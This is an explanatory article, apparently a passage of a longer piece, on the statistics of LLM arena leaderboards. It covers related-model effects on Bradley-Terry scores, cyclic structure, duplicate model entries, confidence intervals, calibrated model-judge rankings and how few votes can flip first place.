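This k works like a prompt's discrimination, but it applies to a pair of models. Unrelated pairs have k = 1 by definition. The estimates are 1.37 for versions (95% interval 1.20–1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14–1.34) and 1.12 for models from the same lab (1.01–1.19). At k = 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%.

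The best-measured example is Llama 3. The 70B version won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes (those with a winner) against the 8B version, a gap of 105 Elo points. Their results against other models predicted 60.3%, a gap of 73 points. A preview version of Yi-Large won 65% of its 229 decisive votes against the final version, compared with an expected 55%.

The table gives the multipliers under other choices of data and method.

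| Votes and method | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, ties dropped | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| Ties kept, with Davidson's formula | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Ties as half-wins | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| English prompts only | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Code prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| First four weeks of each model left out | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Votes from April to July 2025 | 1.24 | 1.15 | 1.17 |

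Adjusting for the prompt mix or for the week of the vote changed almost nothing. Ties matter more, because related models tie more often than unrelated ones (44% of votes for versions, against 35%), and counting those ties as half-wins pulls their odds back towards even. Since Arena uses half-wins, the error in its scores is probably closer to the third row than the first.

The 2025 replication provides weaker evidence, with 135,634 votes (about a thirteenth of the earlier total) on 53 newer models. Taken together, its three multipliers differ from 1 by more than chance would explain (p = 0.004), but no single one is clearly above 1. The estimates are consistent with the earlier ones, and pooling the two sets gives multipliers of 1.35, 1.25 and 1.12.

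Correcting for this barely changes the leaderboard. The corrected order has a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the original, the average model moves by 2.2 Elo points, and no model moves by more than 8. The effect is small because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models, which follow the rule, and because a multiplier stretches the gap between two related models without changing which one is ahead.

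The error matters more to a lab that wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. On held-out votes, plain scores put the log-odds between related models about 9% too close to zero, and the correction roughly halves that error. But when the 2024 multipliers were applied to the 2025 models, they tended to overshoot and showed no clear gain in predicting who would win. Collecting direct votes between the two versions is safer. In a simulation based on the fitted multipliers, the estimate of a new model's win rate against its predecessor was off by 3.0 percentage points after 1,000 decisive votes against unrelated opponents, and by 1.5 points after 1,000 votes against the predecessor. With 3,000 votes, the errors were 2.7 and 0.9 points. The first error fell little because more votes against unrelated opponents do not remove the bias.

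### Why similar answers are easier to tell apart

Near-copies can be easier to separate from each other than from unrelated models. The economist Gérard Debreu gave the classic example in 1960, with two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener who compares them judges only the few details that differ, so the better recording wins reliably. When either is compared with a recording of a different piece, the result depends largely on the listener's taste in music.

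The psychologist Louis Thurstone's older account of comparison turns this into a formula. Each answer's appeal is the model's strength plus random noise, for everything peculiar to that answer and that voter. If the noise in two answers has correlation ρ, shared noise cancels when a voter compares them, and the spread of the difference shrinks in proportion to √(1 − ρ). The same gap in strength then decides more votes. Relative to pairs with uncorrelated noise,

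k = 1/√(1 − ρ)

A correlation of 0.47 gives the multiplier of 1.37 for versions, and 0.20 gives the 1.12 for models from one lab.

If this is right, decisiveness should depend on how alike the answers are. In the 2025 votes, pairs whose answers were one standard deviation more alike in wording were 1.12 times as decisive, and once the fit included wording, the models' family added almost nothing. In the 2024 votes with published answers, similar formatting was the best single predictor, and family still helped. In both sets, similar wording or formatting predicts decisiveness better than similar meaning does. These are correlations, though, and models from one family write alike for many reasons.

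Xing proposes limited attention as another source of misfit. Some differences between answers are harder to notice than others, so votes can split almost evenly even when the answers differ greatly in quality. If so, votes on pairs that are hard to tell apart should look less decisive than the models' strengths imply. Votes between related models look more decisive than their strengths imply, so limited attention can't be the main explanation for their misfit, though it may still matter for other pairs.

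Sibling models may also be strong on the same kinds of prompt, or appeal to the same voters. Giving every model a separate score for each of 20 prompt topics did not remove the effect in the 2025 votes. Finer differences between prompts could still contribute to it, and arena votes provide no way to distinguish shared noise from disagreement among voters.

### Splitting results into a ranking and a remainder

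The chain rule can fail even without an ordinary cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Xing gives an example in which every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, yet the fit produces the wrong order. On the Elo scale, A might lead both B and C by 20 points in direct votes, while B leads C by 100. With an equal number of votes on each pairing, the fit puts B about 13 points above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

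The Hodge decomposition shows where the 13 points come from. It splits the direct results into a part that a set of scores can reproduce exactly and a remainder made up of cycles, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

| Pairing | Direct lead | Part that fits a ranking | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 20 | −13 | 33 |
| B over C | 100 | 67 | 33 |
| C over A | −20 | −53 | 33 |

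The direct leads add up to 100 points around the loop from A to B to C and back to A. Differences between scores always add up to zero around a loop, so the decomposition spreads the 100 points evenly over the three pairings and assigns the rest of each lead to the ranking. The ranking scores solve the same least squares equations, with the same Laplacian, as Massey's method for college football. A Bradley-Terry fit gives nearly the same scores when the gaps are small.

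In a larger graph, the remainder has two parts. The curl is the inconsistency around triangles of competitors that have all met. The harmonic part is the inconsistency around longer loops that triangles don't fill, such as a ring of four models in which each has met its two neighbors but not the model opposite. The harmonic part is zero when every pair has met, but it could be nonzero on a site with as many missing pairings as Arena.

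*The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) builds the curl into a statistical model. The log-odds of each pairing are the sum of a difference in strengths, a cyclic term and the effect of known features of the pairing. A prior shrinks the cyclic terms towards zero unless the results support them. The model estimates the probability that the competitors can be ranked at all, and groups them into blocks where a finer order would be unjustified. It recovered the components accurately in simulations and was also applied to two sets of dominance contests between animals. Applying it to Arena's text leaderboard would be much harder, because 427 models have 90,525 independent cyclic terms and there are only about a hundred votes per possible pairing.

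### Do human votes contain cycles?

Chance alone makes any set of votes look partly cyclic, so a test has to check whether the cyclic part is larger than chance would produce. Xing took 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, dropped the ties and kept pairings with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 32 models, 74 pairings and 15,001 votes. Cyclic terms made up 4.2% of the total, measured by squared log-odds, compared with 31% in the example with A, B and C. In 2,000 sets of votes simulated from the Bradley-Terry formula, the cyclic share averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of the sets.

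The excess remained when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pairing. It was largest on coding prompts, at 8.1% against an expected 4.5%, and absent on mathematics, although each category had too few votes for a firm result. When ties counted as half-wins, the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). The formula loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after an allowance for noise, compared with the one bit carried by the outcome of an even match.

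So human votes do seem to break the chain rule by more than chance, but only slightly, and the misfit need not consist of real cycles. Related models alone would produce some of it. If votes between two related models are more lopsided than their results against a third model imply, the log-odds around that triangle don't add up to zero, even though all three have a clear order. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found an outright winner in an early set of arena votes. GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, although the win rates violated stricter conditions for a consistent order. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, formulas that can represent cycles but had to learn the exceptional pairings from votes alone improved predictions by at most 0.02% overall, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairings absent from their training data.

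Luo and Liu (2026), in *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection*, test whether votes contain more of a ranking than random results would. For eight models of the LLaMA family, one set of scores accounted for 79.8% of the variation in results across languages, compared with 26.4% expected if the direction of each result were random. For two models based on Pythia, an open model, the figures were 75.8% and 67.8%, which is no clear difference, even though one of the two won 109 of their 164 matches. Two competitors cannot form a cycle, so the result was unclear because some languages favoured one model and some the other, and nine languages were too few to outweigh that disagreement. Luo and Liu stress that such a result does not show that a ranking is absent.

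Cycles may be more common in sport, where one team's style of play can cause problems for a particular opponent. Singh and Davidov found persistent cyclic structure among American professional basketball teams.

### Votes by model judges

A language model judging answers to a single prompt can form a cycle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Few human voters can do this, because they rarely see three answers to the same prompt. In the round-robin study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo produced cycles about twice as often when the three models were close in quality as when they were far apart. Differences in quality mattered little for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and many of its cycles came from a preference for answers in one position on the page.

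Averaging over prompts removes most of these cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's judgments over all prompts, showing each pair in both orders, no three of the 20 models formed a cycle. A few cycles appeared when they showed each pair in only one random order. The averages still broke the chain rule, so the ranking of two models could depend on which fixed opponent they faced.

Model judges can also compare three answers at once, which Arena's voters never do. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* uses such comparisons to test the red bus/blue bus prediction. If commuters can choose between a car and a red bus, adding an identical blue bus should take riders from the red bus and leave the car's share unchanged. Four judges made 138,400 choices between answers to 200 arena prompts. When the third answer came from a sibling of one model, instead of an unrelated model of similar strength,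 the other model's odds against that model rose by about 10%. Within single prompts the average effect was about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero, so part of the 10% probably reflects siblings doing well on the same prompts. The evidence from people is weaker. In a separate study, 1,396 people rated up to four answers on one screen, and the effect was clear only for Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

### Entering the same model twice

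Each vote on an arena compares two answers, so a copy of a model takes wins from the original only when the two are paired, whereas two similar candidates in an election split the vote. A producer therefore loses little by entering a copy, and the copy changes the set of opponents that other models face.

A football league settles its list of clubs before the season, and each club enters one team. Suppose 20 equally good clubs each had a 5% chance of the title. If one club could enter five identical teams, the league would have 24 teams and that club's chance would rise to 5/24, or 21%, without any improvement in its football. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula for k copies among n producers. Arena lets developers decide how many models to enter, and the copies need not be exact; two snapshots from the same training run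 would be close enough.

Hays and colleagues assume conditions that favour the arena: the Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right, every voter has the same preferences and every pair meets equally often. Adding a copy of a model then has two effects. It gives the producer another chance at a luckily high score, since the votes are finite. Private test versions do much the same, except that here both copies stay on the public board. The copy also adds a competitor, which shifts everyone's scores a little, up or down. They prove that, with enough models and enough votes per pairing, the first effect outweighs the second whenever the model has a real chance of leading a leaderboard its producer cares about and the producer is not already sure to lead it. That leaderboard could be narrow, such as one for open-weight models or for models below a certain price.

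To estimate the gain, they treated Arena's scores on 1 January 2026 as the true scores, simulated new votes and recorded the rank of the better copy. On the coding, expert and multi-turn boards, which had fewer than 30 votes per pairing, a single copy raised some models by seven or eight places on average. Those models were in crowded parts of the ranking, where a few points change a model's rank by many places. The gain was much smaller on the main text board, which has more votes. The best models also gained little, since a model that never falls below third place can rise by at most two places.

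More votes would shrink these gains, but they don't help when the chain rule fails. In the example where A narrowly beats both rivals and B beats C easily, a second copy of C gives B another easy opponent. B's false lead over A then grows from about 13 points to 29, however many votes the site collects. A producer that owned both B and C would gain by entering C twice. On a board with hundreds of models, a single copy would have a far smaller effect.

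### A ranking that discounts copies

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each producer submits a ranking of its own models. The site fits Bradley-Terry scores as usual, then lowers some of them so that no model outscores one its producer ranked higher.

The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B that scored 1052 and 1069 in Singh and colleagues' audit show how this would work. Both scores would stand if the producer had ranked the higher-scoring copy first, but otherwise both copies would score 1052. Since the copies are identical, the producer can only guess which to rank first, so its best score is on average the same as if it had entered the model once. The site doesn't need to detect copies, which would be difficult when it can't inspect a company's model.

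The protection is approximate because a copy still counts as a new competitor, but a producer's possible gain shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate. In the simulations, copies gained almost nothing on average and at most about two places. If producers rank their own models correctly, the largest error in any score cannot increase. The simulated rankings also came closer to the true order, often by dozens of swaps between neighbouring models, and they stayed closer even when producers made moderate mistakes.

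Producers may have reasons to misreport how their models rank. Suppose a lab has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight one that could lead the open-weight board. If the lab ranks them honestly, bad luck for the closed model can lower the open-weight model's score, so the lab might put the open-weight model first. Applying the rule separately within each leaderboard removes this incentive, but two models may then appear in different orders on different boards. Another variant ignores the producer's ranking once the votes clearly separate two models, which protects the leaderboard from a lab that misjudges its own models.

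The problem is harder because arenas keep accepting new models. A producer could enter copies one at a time, see each score before entering the next, and rank each new copy above the earlier ones until one scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this case for future work.

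## How certain the order is

Entering copies of a model helps partly because every score contains some luck. How much luck affects the gap between two models' scores depends on the number of votes and where those votes lie in the comparison graph.

### Votes as wires

In the league of four, where A, B, C and D form a chain, the Bradley-Terry fit puts A 361 Elo points above D. We can calculate how uncertain that gap is by treating the comparison graph as an electrical network. Each pairing is a wire with resistance 1/(n p(1 − p)), where n is the number of matches and p is the probability that one side wins. The variance of the estimated gap between any two competitors, measured in log-odds, is the effective resistance between them, which is what a meter would read with one probe on each.

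| Pairing | Matches | Conductance | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 90 | 20 | 0.05 |
| B–C | 30 | 6.67 | 0.15 |
| C–D | 90 | 20 | 0.05 |

Resistances along a chain add, so the variance of the A–D gap is 0.25 and its standard error is 0.5, or 87 Elo points. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 190 to 530 points. The 30 matches between B and C account for three fifths of the variance, although they make up only a seventh of the schedule.

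If the same 210 matches had been spread evenly, with 35 for each of the six pairings, the standard error of the A–D gap would be about 55 points. Current would flow from A to D both directly and through B or C, and parallel routes lower the resistance. But the gap between A and B, which had 90 direct matches in the original league, would be less certain, with a standard error of 48 points instead of 39.

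Where extra matches would help most also depends on the network. Adding 60 matches to the original league lowers the standard error of the A–D gap from 87 points to 83 if they are all between A and B, to 67 if they are between B and C, and to 55 if A and D play each other for the first time. The A–D matches help most even though each one is less informative, because A would win eight out of nine.

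The analogy comes from the likelihood. The more sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, the more precisely the votes determine the strengths. For the Bradley-Terry model, the matrix of these curvatures is a Laplacian, with n p(1 − p) in place of the number of meetings, and electrical engineers use the same matrix to relate currents to voltages. Fang and colleagues describe this as the key insight behind recent proofs about uneven schedules. (The result is an approximation that improves as votes accumulate.)

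Those proofs also bound the largest error in any score, using a measure of the worst bottleneck in the graph. One such measure, the Cheeger constant, is the lowest ratio found among all the ways of splitting the competitors into two groups. The ratio is the number of matches between the groups divided by the number of appearances in the group with fewer appearances. In the league of four, the worst split separates A and B from C and D, with a ratio of 30/210, or 0.14. The even schedule's lowest ratio is 0.67.

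Fang and colleagues show a graph of men's tennis in which the players cluster by period, because few careers overlap for long. Arena's models must cluster in a similar way. Another 10,000 votes between this month's models would barely reduce the uncertainty about the gap between any of them and a model from 2023, because that uncertainty comes from the comparisons linking models from different years.

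### How Arena computes its intervals

Until 23 July 2025, Arena estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping, as Ricci did for the strategy game. Arena resampled the record many times, refitted the scores each time, and took each model's confidence interval from the spread of its scores. It then switched to a formula that needs only one fit, and reported that the two methods gave almost the same intervals.

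The formula rests on the central limit theorem for a broad class of estimators. In its standard form, the covariance of the scores is

H⁻¹ V H⁻¹

where H is the curvature matrix, now including the weight of each vote, and V measures how much the votes scatter around their expected results. Each vote contributes to V by the square of its weight. If every vote has weight 1 and the Bradley-Terry formula is correct, V equals H and the expression reduces to H⁻¹, which gives the effective resistances.

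Reweighting breaks this equality and widens the intervals. When several routes connect two models, the most precise estimate relies on each route in proportion to its conductance, as an unweighted fit does. Equal pair weights make the fit rely too much on routes with few votes, as in the earlier example of three equally strong models. Reweighting would change nothing in the league of four, because only one route connects any two competitors.

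The new formula still measures only sampling error. It estimates how much the scores would change if Arena collected another set of votes with the same schedule and the same kinds of voters and prompts. If no set of strengths fits the true win rates, a score can be misleading even if its interval is narrow.

### From intervals to ranks

*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on Arena by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first on the text leaderboard for 23–29 November 2026, with 1527 points. Gemini 4 Argon had 1520, and Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder had 1512 each. A seven-point lead means users would prefer Carbon to Argon 51% of the time. Arena would need about 9,500 votes between the two, not counting ties, to establish this lead at the 95% level from direct votes alone.

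Further down, the scores are even closer. A week earlier, IT之家 reported that places seven to ten were within two points of each other, and telling apart two models with a two-point gap would take about 116,000 direct votes between them. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 29th to 27th between the two weeks by gaining one point.

To show how little such moves mean, Arena reports two figures for each model. The raw rank is its place when the models are sorted by score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst rank that the confidence intervals allow:

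- best rank = 1 + the number of models whose lower end is above this model's upper end
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other models whose upper end is above this model's lower end

The second count has to leave out the model itself, since its own upper end is always above its lower end.

IT之家 published the intervals and vote counts for the top ten models in the week of 31 August to 6 September 2026. The table shows six of these models. Each rank spread compares a model only with the others in the top ten, so including models further down could extend the spread to a worse rank.

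| Place | Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 1507 ± 5 | 27,189 | 1–6 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1505 ± 4 | 72,099 | 1–6 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1504 ± 11 | 2,906 | 1–10 |
| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1498 ± 3 | 76,015 | 2–10 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1494 ± 4 | 61,238 | 3–10 |
| 8 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 1494 ± 9 | 5,125 | 1–10 |

Claude Fable 5's interval runs from 1502 to 1512. No other model's lower end is above 1512, so Fable 5's best possible rank is 1. Five others have upper ends above 1502, so its worst possible rank is 6. Gemini 3.8 Flash, in eighth place, could be the best model, but Claude Opus 4.6, in sixth, could not, because Opus 4.6 has 15 times as many votes and therefore a narrower interval.

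More votes narrow an interval less than one might expect. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) has about 25 times as many votes as Claude Fable 5.1. If all votes were equally useful and the opponents' strengths were known, its interval would be a fifth as wide as Fable's, about ± 2. The actual interval is ± 4 because the opponents' scores are uncertain and reweighting reduces the benefit of votes on pairings that already have many.

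Rank spreads are a conservative way to judge which model is better. The intervals of the two versions of Opus 4.6 touch at 1501, so neither version counts as clearly better. But the higher score is unlikely to be at the bottom of its interval while the lower score is at the top of its own. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gap is 7 ± 5 points, which excludes zero. Arena also calls two models tied whenever their rank spreads overlap, which is even more conservative. By that rule, Claude Fable 5 and the sixth-placed Opus 4.6 are tied, although their score intervals don't overlap.

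Some caution is reasonable on a board with hundreds of models, since about one in twenty 95% intervals misses the true value by chance. But a reader choosing between two models needs an interval for the gap between them, which the leaderboard doesn't give. Statisticians have also developed methods that directly estimate a range for a competitor's rank, and Fang and colleagues single out a bootstrap method as effective.

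### What the intervals leave out

The interval around a model's score is calculated as if all votes came from the same mix of prompts and voters, but that mix changes over time. If it changes between the periods when two models are on the site, their scores can differ for that reason alone, even if both intervals are narrow.

Real scores seem steady over short periods. From early September to late November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 (High) went from 1505 to 1503, Kimi K3 from 1489 to 1488, and Qwen 3.8 Max from 1480 to 1484. All three changes are smaller than the intervals. This is a weak test of drift because the later scores still include the earlier votes, and it can't show whether a model that left the site in 2024 would earn the same score today.

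The calculation also treats votes as independent, but one person's votes reflect the same tastes and often concern the same subject. If each person casts k votes on a pairing, and any two votes by the same person have a correlation of r, the variance of the result is 1 + (k − 1)r times as large as for independent votes. With ten votes each and a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1.9 times as large, which should make the interval 38% wider. Most arena visitors vote only a few times, and on different pairings, so the error is probably small on the main leaderboard. It could matter on a specialised leaderboard that depends on a few dozen enthusiasts. An arena could account for it by resampling people instead of votes.

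Selection does more damage. If a developer releases only the best of 27 equally good private variants, as in the earlier example, its score is about two standard errors too high on average. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the interval around the winner lies entirely above the true strength about half the time. (All 27 scores stay below that limit with probability 0.975²⁷, which is 50%.)

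A milder version affects first place on any leaderboard, because the model at the top of a tight group has probably been lucky.

### Calibrated intervals for model judges

Rankings based on votes by model judges need intervals that account for the judges' bias as well as sampling error, because collecting more votes reduces only the sampling error. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* sets the width of its intervals by measuring how far judges' scores have differed from human scores in the past.

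The study used votes on 55 models from a public set of about 100,000 arena matches. Eight language models each rejudged about 25,000 of the matches. Each judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, with the answers presented in both orders. The difference s between the two answers' average scores decided the judge's vote.

Bradley-Terry fits to these votes put the models in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with the human ranking. But they scored strong models too high and weak ones too low, with an average error of 45.9 Elo points, because a narrow preference, such as 9 marks against 8, counted as a full win, just like 8 against 2. Human voters disagree much more often about narrow cases. When both the human and the judge picked a winner, they agreed only 53% of the time for the smallest differences in marks and 85%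 for differences above 4.

The remedy is to replace each win with a probability,

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βs))

and to fit the scores to these probabilities. The number β is estimated from human votes on other models, so a new model needs no human votes of its own. With β = 0.5, a lead of one mark counts as a 62% win and a lead of four marks as an 88% win. This cut the average error to 17.9 points and hardly changed the order.

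The researchers built the intervals by conformal prediction, using 27 models with both human and judge scores. For each model, they divided the error of the judge's score by that score's bootstrap standard error. They used the 26th smallest ratio as the multiplier for new models' standard errors. If new models resemble the 27, at least 90% of the intervals should contain the human score. On the other 28 models, 92–96% did. The typical interval was 74 to 143 points wide, depending on the judge, which is 39–70% narrower than with ordinary wins and losses.

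Even the best of these intervals, at roughly ±37 points, is far too wide to order the leading models, since only 45 points separated first place from thirtieth on Arena's November leaderboard. The method is more useful to a developer who wants a cheap estimate of where a new model belongs. Its guarantee holds only on average over models like those used for calibration, so a new family of models or a change in prompts could invalidate it. The method also doesn't remove a judge's bias toward models related to it.

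Arenas could apply the same idea to human votes. Arena could measure how far past preliminary scores moved after release and widen the intervals on new ones to match, instead of labelling them "preliminary". The wider intervals would account for changes in voters and prompts as well as the luck of selection, without a separate theory for each.

### When two votes decide first place

Another way to test a ranking is to check whether removing a few votes would change it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* applies this test to votes from several arenas and, for comparison, to results from professional basketball and tennis.

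Testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the votes that contribute most, and fully refits the scores without them. The refit confirms every reversal, but the search could miss a smaller set of votes that would also reverse the order.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extends the method to added and reversed votes and analyses seven of the same data sets. The table gives how many removals (from the first study) and how many reversals (from the second) were enough to change first place.

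| Data | Matches | Removals | Share removed | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 3 |
| Professional basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% | 15 |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% | 6 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.094% | 25 |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 12 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | – |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 3 |
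| MT-bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 46 |

Reversing a vote should do more than removing it, since it also adds a vote for the other side. The first row seems to contradict this only because the two studies searched differently. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed five removals there instead of the two found by the earlier study, and 179 instead of 18 on WebDev Arena. These counts show that a ranking can change, but they don't reliably measure how stable it is.

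In the Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 held the top two places, and removing two votes moves the second-placed version into first. In those votes, it lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such defeats have a large effect because a vote moves the scores in proportion to the difference between its result and the expected one. If a model is expected to win 95% of the time, a defeat lowers its score almost twice as much as a defeat by an equal would.

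### Any close contest, or only arenas?

Much of this fragility would appear in any close contest. The top two models were nearly tied, so two votes were enough to change their order. Removing only 17 of nearly 110,000 basketball games also changed the order, a smaller share than for any arena except the human votes on Chatbot Arena.

The tiny percentages also make the ranking seem more fragile than it is. When two evenly matched competitors play n matches, a lead becomes statistically clear once the leader has about 2√n more wins than losses. Removing that many of its wins erases the lead. That is 20% of the matches when n is 100, 2% when n is 10,000 and 0.2% when n is a million, even though the evidence for the lead is equally strong in all three cases.

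Removing votes at random is much less likely to change the leader. When the first study dropped a random 1% of the votes in each of 100 trials, the leader never changed in eight of the nine data sets. On Chatbot Arena, the ninth, the leader stayed the same in 77 of the 100 trials, which again suggests that the top two models were almost tied.

Rankings that allow for uncertainty are harder to change, but they can still be changed. In the first study, it took 29 removals to alter the set of models in first place on Chatbot Arena under Arena's older rule, which ranked a model below another only if their intervals did not overlap. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked of two neighbours had to end up above the other with no overlap. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of their scores. They computed the intervals with a shortcut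 that uses only the information in each model's own matches. In the league of four, the shortcut would give the A–D gap a standard error of 55 points instead of 87, because it does not account for the thin link between B and C.

The order as a whole was stable. Reversing thirty votes, chosen to disrupt the ranking of 64 models as much as possible, lowered Kendall's tau to about 0.985, which means that roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models changed order. Oyarhoseini and colleagues count this as a lack of robustness, but a reader who wants to know which models are broadly better would hardly notice the change.

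MT-bench was the most stable of the language-model rankings. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* suggests that this is because it uses 80 prepared questions and expert judges. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and GPT-4 was well ahead of Claude-v1 in second place. A wide lead is hard to overturn whoever the judges are, so the comparison doesn't show whether the stability came from the careful design or from the size of the lead.

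Removing a whole competitor can change a ranking more than removing scattered votes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the Chatbot Arena data, along with its 6.2% of the matches, and 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Deleting a model removes every comparison that links it to the others, and the best-connected models had the largest effect. In basketball, deleting one team with 0.5% of the games moved 27 others, one of them by 13 places. Unlike sports teams, models in arenas retire all the time, though Arena limits the harm by keeping their old votes.

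The clearest difference between arenas and basketball is that any stranger can add a result to an arena's record by casting a vote. The votes that affect the ranking most can be odd ones between very unequal models. Earlier research cited in both studies found that a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million could change the top of the ranking. Oyarhoseini and colleagues moved chosen models into or out of the top places with about a fifth fewer interventions than the method in that research. Filters for suspicious voters make such manipulation harder in practice.

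An arena's operators could use the same calculations to protect its ranking by delaying an update or inspecting the votes when a change at the top depends on very few of them. They could also collect new votes on the pairings that would reduce uncertainty most. In the Chatbot Arena data, adding 25 well-chosen votes, or 0.04% of the total, lowered the overall uncertainty by about 1%, while adding 25 votes on random pairings did not lower it.
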